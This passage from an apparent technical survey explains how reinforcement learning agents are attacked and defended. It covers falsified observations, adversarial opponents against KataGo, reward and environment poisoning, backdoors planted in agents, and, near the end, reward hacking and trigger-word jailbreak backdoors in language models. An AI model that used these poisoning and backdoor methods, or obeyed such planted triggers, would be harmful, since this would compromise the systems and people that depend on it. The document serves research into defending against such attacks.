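These experiments showed that attacks work, but not how bad the worst one could be. To study the worst case, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, which adds two things to an ordinary MDP. The first is a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The second is the attacker's rule $\nu$, which picks one of them, $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\hat{s}$, but the environment responds to that action according to $s$. A false GPS reading doesn't change where the car is, but it can lead the driver to steer into a wall.

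If the policy $\pi$ stays fixed, its value under the worst possible attacker satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right].$$

The attacker picks the false state that gives the victim the lowest sum of immediate reward and future value. The equation has the same form as the equation for an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, with a minimum in place of the maximum. So the attacker also faces a reinforcement learning problem, in which the state is the true state, the actions are the false states in $B(s)$, and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The victim is part of the attacker's environment because its policy is frozen.

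Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore serve as an attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such attackers against simulated robots. Training required running the victim but not seeing its weights. An undefended four-legged robot, Ant, normally scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, and the robot more or less stopped. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

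The agent's problem is harder. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always best in every state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is not always true in a state-adversarial MDP. In their three-state counterexample, the attacker can make the agent mistake one state for another, so that the normally best policy earns nothing. A policy that acts at random earns something, because an attacker cannot mislead an agent that ignores its observations. In some problems, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state, so the agent has to give up value in one state to protect value in another.

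Memory can help an agent cope with false observations. Suppose an attacker can shift a robot's reported position in a corridor by at most one cell. A reading of "cell 5" could then mean cell 4, 5 or 6. If the robot remembers that it was in cell 3 and took one step right, it can conclude that it is in cell 4. When the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which it must infer the true state from its observations. The best policy for such a problem usually depends on past observations and actions.

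The later paper by Zhang and colleagues demonstrates this on a small grid with traps. The agent used a table instead of a neural network, so there was no badly fitted function to exploit. Its policy was optimal without an attack, but an attacker who could shift the observed position by one cell sent the agent into a trap repeatedly. A policy with an eight-state memory avoided almost all the damage. Making a neural network less sensitive to small changes would not have fixed the first policy, because the weakness lay in the policy itself.

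### The cost of computing attack and defence

The imbalance between attack and defence extends to the computation each needs. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who can change any combination of the true state, the observation, the action and the reward. (This is Jeremy McMahan, not the McMahan of federated averaging.) They split each time step into four smaller steps, one for each opportunity to interfere, and showed that the attacker's problem is also an MDP. If rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them, this MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so the attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time.

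The defender must choose a policy first, knowing that the attacker will then respond as well as possible. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from partial observability, because even against a single known attack the defender sees only a corrupted version of the state. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can change only other parts of the agent's interaction with its environment, the defender can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time in several settings, including tasks of fixed length.

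McMahan and colleagues illustrate such a defence on a 10 × 10 grid with lava. An agent that walks to the goal by the normal route earns 3. The attacker may interfere only in two corners of the grid that nobody monitors. False observations there reduce the agent's total to −100, and changed actions reduce it to −160. The defended policy takes a path between the two corners and still earns 3, because a safe path of the same length exists and the defender knows where the danger is.

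These results have limited relevance to large systems. "Polynomial" refers to the number of states, and an agent that sees images has far too many states to list, so real attackers, like defenders, have to approximate. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and ordinary software could find a good defence for the trap grid. Still, the experiments with learned attackers fit the theory, since an attacker optimises against a fixed target while a defender has to prepare for every possible attacker.

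### Attacks through another player's behaviour

Most attackers cannot rewrite a robot's sensor readings, but many can affect what it sees by standing in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents to beat agents that had already learned two-player games between simulated humanoid robots and whose policies were held fixed. The opponents won reliably without playing well. Seeing their odd, apparently uncoordinated movements disrupted the victims' control of their own bodies. Victims did better against these opponents when the researchers hid the opponents' positions from them.

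Unlike a false sensor reading, the opponent's body really is where the victim sees it, so a limit on how far a reading may depart from the truth gives no protection. Learning to beat one known opponent is easier than learning to withstand one known attacker on observations, though the next opponent may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed opponent leaves the victim with an ordinary MDP, while a fixed attacker on its observations leaves it with a partially observable one.

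Go provides the best test so far of whether skill alone protects an agent from attack. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary is not a strong Go player. Its most successful method, the "cyclic" attack, leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

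A likely reason is that an agent's data depends on its own policy. In self-play, KataGo mostly met positions that a player like itself would create, which seldom include these rings. If so, adding the missing positions should help, and KataGo's developers began to train on them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and replacing KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none held against new adversaries trained on the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic one.

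This result is discouraging because Go ought to be easy to defend. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can be trained for as long as its owners can afford. A delivery robot has none of these advantages, but a stranger on the pavement usually can't practise millions of times against a copy of its policy, as an attacker can with KataGo.

### What the defences guarantee

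The simplest defence is to copy adversarial training from image classification by attacking the agent while it learns, but this often fails. Zhang and colleagues tried it in 2020 with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. With ordinary training, the agent scored 3,168 when it was not under attack. When they attacked half of the training steps, the agent scored only 174, even without an attack during testing. An agent that misreads its position during training falls over, and then has little useful experience to learn from.

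Their alternative was smoothness regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a permitted change in the observation would alter the agent's choice of action. It follows from a bound on the damage that the worst attacker can do:

$$\max_s \left[V^{\pi}(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}.$$

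$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest change the false observation can make to the probability of any set of actions, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The bound holds for every attacker within the limits, including one who knows the defence, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 182, while the agent's return cannot exceed 10. The bound is therefore informative only if false observations change the action probabilities by less than about 5.5 percentage points in every state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold falls to about half a point. In practice, the bound is more useful as a reason to train with the penalty than as a guarantee about the trained agent.

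The penalty works much better than the bound might suggest. In the 2020 experiments, the strongest of five attacks reduced an ordinary agent's score from 5,271 to 884 on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. The smoothed agent scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack on it. In *Pong*, an attack reduced an ordinary agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while a smoothed agent still scored 21.

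Those were the attacks available at the time, and the learned attacker of 2021 was stronger. On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, the smoothed agent scored 3,668 points under the strongest earlier attack but only 2,908 under the new one. The reward an agent earns under attack in a test is therefore only an upper limit on what it would earn against the best attacker.

Zhang and colleagues then used their attacker as a defence by training it and the agent in alternation. They also gave some agents memory, using a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, and added the smoothness penalty to some of these. To get a typical result, they trained 21 agents in each configuration and reported the one with median robustness. The first number in each cell is the mean score without an attack, and the second is the lowest mean score under any of six types of attack, which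 included hundreds of separately trained attackers.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness | Learned attacker and memory | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

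The combination gave the best score under attack on all four robots. Under the worst attack, it scored 56% to 72% of what an ordinary agent scores when not attacked. Without an attack, its loss in score compared with an ordinary agent ranged from none on Hopper to about 14% on Walker2d. Smoothness alone cut HalfCheetah's normal score by almost half. Memory alone did not help much. Agents with memory but no learned attacker in training still scored below zero under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah. This fits the idea that an agent has two separate weaknesses, a network that overreacts to small changes in its input and a policy that does not account for false observations.

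Training against a learned attacker does not guarantee that an agent will withstand other attackers. The agent has practised against only one series of attackers, and the experience with Go suggests that a new one may still succeed. The tests on robots are more convincing than tests with a fixed attack because they included new attackers trained against the finished agents. However, they assumed that the attacker respects a fixed limit on each sensor reading.

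An ensemble defence combines several imperfect ones. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) puts three filters in front of a simulated driving agent. The first adds random noise to the observation, the second is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reconstruct normal observations, and the third keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. The agent acts on the average of the three outputs and needs no retraining. On a simulated motorway, an attack using the fast gradient sign method cut the mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Each filter alone raised the reward only to about 7, while the average of all three raised it to 18.38, with a collision rate of 0.09. In an easier task, merging into traffic, the defence raised the reward under attack from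 2.90 to 11.49, almost the 11.93 achieved without an attack.

However, the attacker in these tests computed each change from the policy alone, ignoring the filters. An adaptive attacker would include them in the calculation and could average over the random noise. Such attackers have defeated promising defences before. Defensive distillation, an early method for protecting image classifiers, looked effective until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that got past it. Lin and colleagues used the same attack on their Atari agents. The driving results therefore show only that the filters help against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

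Certified defences aim to prove that no attack within a given limit can succeed. For an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, a program can calculate lower and upper bounds on each action's estimate that hold for every permitted change to the observation. If the preferred action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, no attacker within the limit can change the choice, however skilled they are or however much they know about the defence.

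The ranges come from a simplified version of the network and are usually wider than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists. One of the smoothed *Pong* agents from 2020 kept its perfect score under attack even though the method could certify none of its actions. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained with the same simplified calculation were easier to certify.

Certifying individual actions also guarantees that an attacker cannot change an episode only if every action in it is certified. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being certified, the chance that all of them are is 82% over 20 steps and 13% over 200. One successful attack on an uncertified step can take the agent to states where nobody has checked its actions, and errors can compound from there. The certificates also cover only small changes to the input, which in the Atari tests were at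 most 1/255 per pixel, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. No certificate of this kind covers an opponent who builds a strange but real position on a Go board.

### Federated models

After training, a federated image classifier is an ordinary deep network. Although it was trained on many clients' data, an attacker with its weights can compute gradients and make adversarial examples just as they could for a centrally trained one. Lei and colleagues are therefore right to mark both deep and federated learning "Yes" for adversarial attacks.

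Federated learning differs from central training in who has the model's weights. A company that trains a classifier centrally can keep it on a server, so outsiders can only query it or build a substitute network and hope that their adversarial examples transfer. In federated averaging, every participating client has the full model and can use it to plan a white-box attack on the finished system. A client that last took part some rounds ago has an older version, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks for the same task, and two versions of one network are closely related.

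Results from Mądry and colleagues give a rough idea of how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 64% of images correctly when the attacker had to rely on transfer, but 46% when the attacker had the weights. Attackers also have this advantage outside federated learning when a developer publishes a model's weights or installs the model on customers' phones.

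Federated learning also makes adversarial training, the usual defence, more awkward. The server has no training images from which to make adversarial examples, so the clients would have to make their own. Each example takes several extra passes through the network, and Wu and colleagues cite a warning that adversarial training can be impractical where computing resources are scarce. Phones have this limitation. In federated reinforcement learning, each participant also receives a policy that it can run as often as it likes, and a learned attacker needs only a frozen policy to practise against.

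## What can an attacker do by corrupting training data or rewards?

An attacker who can interfere with training can shape the policy itself instead of having to fool a finished one. The damage remains after the attack ends. The policy may perform badly all the time, or it may perform well until a trigger appears.

### Poisoned datasets in deep learning

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker typically adds a small pattern to some of the training images and gives them the same wrong label. Nothing in the dataset contradicts the link between pattern and label, so the network learns it along with the normal task. Clients in federated learning can do the same to their local data, and can also tamper with the updates they send.

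Language models are exposed to poisoning because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of them were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, which included more than 20 times as much clean text.

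A bigger dataset therefore does not dilute the effect of poisoned data, as people had assumed it would, and it gives an attacker more places to insert such data. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

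The poisoned documents in these experiments did not change during training. A reinforcement learner gives an attacker more opportunities, because its rewards arrive during training and its actions determine which data come next.

### The smallest change that flips a policy

In reward poisoning, the attacker changes the rewards the agent receives. The attacker can do this without breaking into the system if the rewards come from users, as when a recommender system learns from clicks or a language model learns from people's ratings. In environment poisoning, the attacker may also change the transitions, so that an action leads to a different state than it normally would.

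Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat both as optimisation problems. The attacker picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest change that makes it the best policy by some margin $m$. For rewards, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat{R}} \|\hat{R} - R\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger, \hat{R}) \ge \rho(\pi, \hat{R}) + m \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi,$$

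where $R$ is the true reward function, $\hat{R}$ the poisoned one, and $\rho$ a policy's average reward per step. The cost is the norm of the change,

$$\|\hat{R} - R\|_p = \Big(\sum_{s,a} |\hat{R}(s,a) - R(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the total of all the changes, and as $p$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest single change.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on every trip. The safe route earns a reward of 1.0 and the exposed route earns 0.8. To make the exposed route look better by 0.1, an attacker has to shift the difference between the rewards by 0.3. The attacker can do this by changing each reward by 0.15, lowering the safe route's to 0.85 and raising the exposed route's to 0.95. If the exposed route only has to look better by some amount, however small, changing each reward by just over 0.1 is enough.

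In longer tasks, the attacker has to overcome the difference in long-run value, which can be much larger than the difference in immediate reward. The target policy also has to outperform many more alternatives. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,023 of them, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to outperform the ten that differ from the target in a single state. The problem then becomes a convex program that ordinary software can solve, and it always has a solution. An attacker who can change the rewards freely can therefore make any policy optimal.

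Poisoning transitions is harder than poisoning rewards. If every state and action earns the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. When an attack is possible, it can work by redirecting the actions the attacker doesn't want towards the state with the worst prospects. In a simulation with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues could always poison the rewards, but no transition attack existed once the required margin exceeded 0.85.

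When an agent is still learning, the attacker's changes to its rewards add up over time. In the delivery example, the two changes of 0.15 add up to 1,500 over 10,000 trips, because the attacker must falsify the reward on every trip. Lowering only the safe route's reward, to 0.7, is a larger change of 0.3, but the attacker makes it only when the robot takes that route. If the robot tries the safe route 200 times before giving up on it, the total is 60. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average change per step needed for this kind of attack falls over time against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. Their bound on the total change rises with the learner's regret, so a learner that quickly settles on the best policy can also be misled with little total change.

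Earlier attacks assume that the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions, but later attacks require less knowledge. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and provably does almost as well as the best attack with full knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made several standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms settle on poor policies by corrupting the rewards at a small fraction of training steps. Their attacks also required no knowledge of the algorithm or of how the environment behaved.

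Some environments are hard to attack with only a little corruption. If rewards are stored in a table, an attacker can change one entry without changing the others. But many learners describe each action by a list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the features of action B are exactly halfway between those of A and C. Whatever the weights, B's reward is the average of the other two, so an attacker can't make B look better than both.

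*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an exact test for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on features. The test computes the largest lead the target policy can gain over other policies while the rewards along its own path stay unchanged. If that lead is positive, the total change the attacker makes to rewards can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, no attack with such slow growth works against every competent learner.

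Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. The attacker achieved the goal in 97% to 100% of the cases classified as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those classified as robust. But different training runs on the same task produced different approximations, some vulnerable and others robust according to the test. A "robust" result therefore applies only to one approximation and one target policy, and the researchers give no guarantee for the original task.

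### Why it helps to watch the learner

A fixed attack follows a rule chosen in advance, such as "always subtract 0.3 when the robot takes the safe route". A dynamic attack also takes into account the agent's current value estimates. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Xuezhou Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares the two against Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated long-run values. The attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$ and counts the steps at which the agent's table still disagrees with the target policy.

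If $\Delta$ is small enough, no attack works. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best long-run return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent eventually learns the right policy $\pi^*$ whenever

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \min_s \Big[ Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \neq \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a) \Big].$$

For the two delivery routes with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gap in brackets is 0.2 and the safe limit is 0.01. The guarantee is conservative, since a fixed attack needs changes of just over 0.1, about ten times the safe limit.

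Above the limit, a fixed attack may have to wait a long time. It works only after the agent has tried all the relevant actions, and an agent that mostly repeats its favourite actions may take a number of steps exponential in the number of states to do so. A dynamic attacker doesn't have to wait. The attack designed by Zhang and colleagues uses temporary rewards to lure the agent to the most distant target state, teaches it the wrong action there, and then moves on to the next without undoing what the agent has already learned. If the attacker cares about $k$ states, the expected number of steps is at most

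$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big[\, kH|S| + D\,(|A|/\varepsilon)^k \Big].$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the agent explores at random. $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart. In a grid world, $D$ grows at most with the square of the number of states, so the bound is polynomial in $|S|$ as long as $k$ grows no faster than $\log |S|$. However, the bound grows exponentially with $k$. With two actions and 10% exploration, the factor $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$ is 20 for one target state and 8,000 for three.

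The theorem requires a $\Delta$ large enough that the cap never constrains the attacker. Its exponential figure for fixed attacks is an upper bound, so it does not prove that every fixed attack is slow. The experiments still support the difference in speed. On chains of 3 to 12 states with the same generous cap, the time needed by the best fixed attack found grew roughly exponentially, while the dynamic attack's grew linearly. On a five-state chain, the dynamic attack needed about 30 steps and a fixed one about 9,430, but that comparison favors the dynamic attacker, who could change each reward by 1 rather than 0.2. When the cap was 0.1 for both, watching the learner gave no advantage.

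### Backdoors in agents

Planting a backdoor in an agent takes more work than planting one in a classifier, because there are no labels to falsify. The attacker has to make the target action look like the best choice whenever the trigger is present. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) added a trigger to a few of the screens that an Atari agent saw during training. At those steps, it set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 if it didn't. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make agents choose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the trigger. In *Breakout* without the trigger, a backdoored agent lasted about as long as a normal one. With the trigger on every screen, it lost a life after about 24 steps, compared with 723 for a normal agent.

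Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 are not always enough. Suppose the target action ends the episode, while another action earns 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later rewards are worth 99, so the agent will ignore the +1 for the target action. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) solves this by waiting until an episode is over, estimating the value of what followed each poisoned step, and subtracting that value from the reward. The target action is then worth 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens next. It also adjusts the reward one step earlier so that the agent's normal behaviour stays the same. SleeperNets achieved 100% success in six environments, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. On a simulated motorway merge, a version of TrojDRL that changed only observations and rewards succeeded 57.2% of the time.

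This adjustment can be detectable because it can require rewards far outside the normal range. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values from −5 to +6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simple range check would catch these values, and that many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range. Their own attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the normal range and instead falsifies the record of what the agent did. It finds steps that turned out well, inserts the trigger into the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns that the target action leads to good results when the trigger is present.

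Q-Incept's attacker still needs access to the agent's stored experience. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only supplies the simulator and can neither see nor change the rewards. In their attack, Daze, the simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulation continues normally. If it doesn't, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones, which leads to poor results in most tasks. The agent therefore learns to obey the trigger from its own, correctly calculated rewards.

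The table gives results for TrojDRL and SleeperNets from the papers that introduced them, and for Q-Incept and Daze from a comparison on four Atari games. Success is how often the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Steps poisoned | Success | Normal return, relative to a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations, rewards, sometimes actions | 0.025% | 99–100% | Similar |
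| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards | As few as 0.0006% | 100% | 96.5–100% |
| Q-Incept | Observations, recorded actions, rewards within the normal range | 0.3% | 99.2–100% | 73–115% |
| Daze | Observations and transitions | 0.3% | 97.6–99.9% | 94–126% |

The wide ranges in the last column partly reflect noise. Q-Incept's 73% comes from *Pacman*, where even clean agents' scores varied widely between training runs.

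Daze also worked on simulated robots with continuous actions, succeeding 92.4% to 98.5% of the time with 1% of steps poisoned. Adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets did much worse. Rathbun and colleagues then transferred the policies to real robots. One wheeled robot normally avoided another at a crossing, but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present.

Backdoors are less reliable on physical robots because robots have several sensors and an attacker can usually influence only some of them. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that an older attack, BadRL, succeeded in only 57.0% of trials on real robots. A new attack designed for this limitation succeeded more often, and the compromised robots still reached their goal in 89.1% of trials without the trigger.

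### Defences and the fixed dataset

Data filtering is the most direct defence for a classifier. The defender looks for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the network, removes them, and retrains on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues tried one such filter, activation clustering, on a backdoored *Breakout* agent. The filter assumes that clean examples with the same output produce similar activity, so a second group with that output is suspicious. But moving left may be the right action in several different situations, which can produce different activity even in a clean agent. Even when one in ten examples was poisoned, splitting the examples into two groups did not separate the poisoned ones from the clean ones. Splitting them into three did, but a defender who didn't already know which examples were poisoned would have had no reason to choose three.

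A classifier can be retrained on the remaining examples, which still have their correct labels, but an agent has no such labels and must collect new experience from the environment, where the attacker may still be active. If the simulator is malicious, as with Daze, the defender never had any clean data for comparison.

Robust estimation keeps the suspicious records but limits their influence. If an action truly earns 1.0 and an attacker changes 5 of 100 recorded rewards to −19, the mean falls to 0 but the median stays at 1.0. Such methods work only if most of the relevant records are uncorrupted. On a fixed dataset, a defender can reasonably assume that an attacker controls at most a few percent of the records. But an online attacker can target a state that the agent has visited only three times, where two false rewards are enough to move the median. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned steps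 may be only 0.3% of the training data, but they make up all the data about the trigger, because states with the trigger normally occur only when the attacker creates them.

A program can enforce limits on reward without a fixed dataset by checking each reward as it arrives. These limits stop attacks that depend on extreme values, but they would miss both changes in the delivery example, which are well within a range of 0 to 1. Q-Incept also stays within the permitted range, and Daze doesn't change the reward function. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is clearly better than the rest. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help if the permitted range also grows tenfold, because the attacker can then make changes ten times as large.

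The defender can also examine the trained policy. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor, but Neural Cleanse, a method developed for classifiers, looks for one by searching for the smallest pattern that makes a network give a particular output on any input. It needs no training data, so a defender could use it on an agent that somebody else trained. In tests by Kiourti and colleagues, it recovered something close to the real trigger when the backdoor always caused the same action, but it failed when the trigger made the agent act at random. It is also not designed for robots whose actions are continuous quantities.

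Other detectors try to recognise or remove triggers in the agent's observations while it runs. Rathbun and colleagues report that carefully designed triggers defeat these detectors, which also need clean data to establish what is normal. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes attacks that plant backdoors through a component of the training software or by altering a finished model, and criticises existing detectors for concentrating on observations.

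For now, protecting the training process is easier than repairing the policy it produces. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose source code the developer can inspect, though they admit that inspection can miss things. Developers often randomise a simulator's appearance and physics so that a policy will cope with the real world, and they could mistake Daze's interference for this randomisation.

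### Learning from a stored log

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset, so a defender keeps most of the advantages they would have in deep learning. They can remove suspicious trajectories and retrain without giving the attacker another chance to corrupt the data. Robust estimation is also more likely to work than in online reinforcement learning, because the attacker can't react to what the agent learns.

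But Zhang and colleagues consider a stored log easier to poison than a live learner, because all the data are available at once. The attacker does not have to steer the agent into particular states and can calculate the whole attack before training starts.

A false reward at the end of a recorded trajectory also changes the estimated values of the states before it. The agent may then make its worst mistake in a state where every recorded reward is true, and a defender who checks only the records for that state will find nothing wrong. Deleting the false record may not be enough if it was one of the few examples of some treatment, because the agent can't try that treatment again.

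The closest experiment used behavioural cloning, which imitates logged actions without using rewards. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) added a small patch to some of the frames in which a driver was accelerating. The recorded actions were all genuine, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. With 2.31% of the dataset poisoned, the trained policy accelerated almost every time it saw the patch. Its normal driving barely suffered until the patch was on 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames. An agent that also learned from rewards might learn that accelerating sometimes has bad results, but only if the log included such results with the patch in view.

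Poisoning one log can also affect the logs that replace it. If a hospital retrains its dosing policy every month on the latest records, last month's policy influenced the doses in those records. An attacker who poisons one month's log therefore affects which doses appear in the next month's log.

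## What risks arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly played games, drove simulated cars or controlled robots. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, usually as the last stage of training. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Both stages are deep learning on fixed data. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce more answers like the ones that scored well.

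### Replies as actions

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, including the prompt and anything that tools have returned. The action is the next reply or tool call, such as a web search or a command run on a computer. Without tools, the episode usually ends after one answer, so a mistake has little chance to compound. With tools, the episode can continue over many steps. If the model fetches a false document, it reasons from that document, and its next command may depend on the result. Whoever runs a website or server that the model contacts therefore controls part of its environment.

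In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people can supply the reward, but they are slow, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and use its scores instead. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running tests on code. The model being trained can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking.

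### How GRPO uses the scores

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, determines how strongly each score changes the model. The older PPO algorithm trains an extra network to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO saves that cost by sampling a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and comparing each with the others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the calculation, in which the reward $R_i$ is 1 if the checking program accepts answer $i$ and 0 if it doesn't:

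$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Another term in the objective penalises the model for differing too much from a reference version.

Suppose the model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is therefore 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58.

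| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a larger effect on training than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from their scores.

An attacker therefore needs only a behaviour that scores better than the alternatives, not an unusually large reward. If a faulty checking program also accepts one of the three wrong answers, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1, while the correct answer's falls from 1.73 to 1. The kind of range check that could catch SleeperNets would miss this, because every reward is still 0 or 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO also gives every token, or word fragment, in an answer the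 same advantage. Training therefore also reinforces any text that an attacker gets into a correct answer.

### Poisoned votes

In the first attacks on human feedback, the attacker could influence the training data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the labels that record which of two answers a person preferred. When a prompt contained a secret trigger word, the trained model would comply with harmful requests in general, including ones that were not in the poisoned data.

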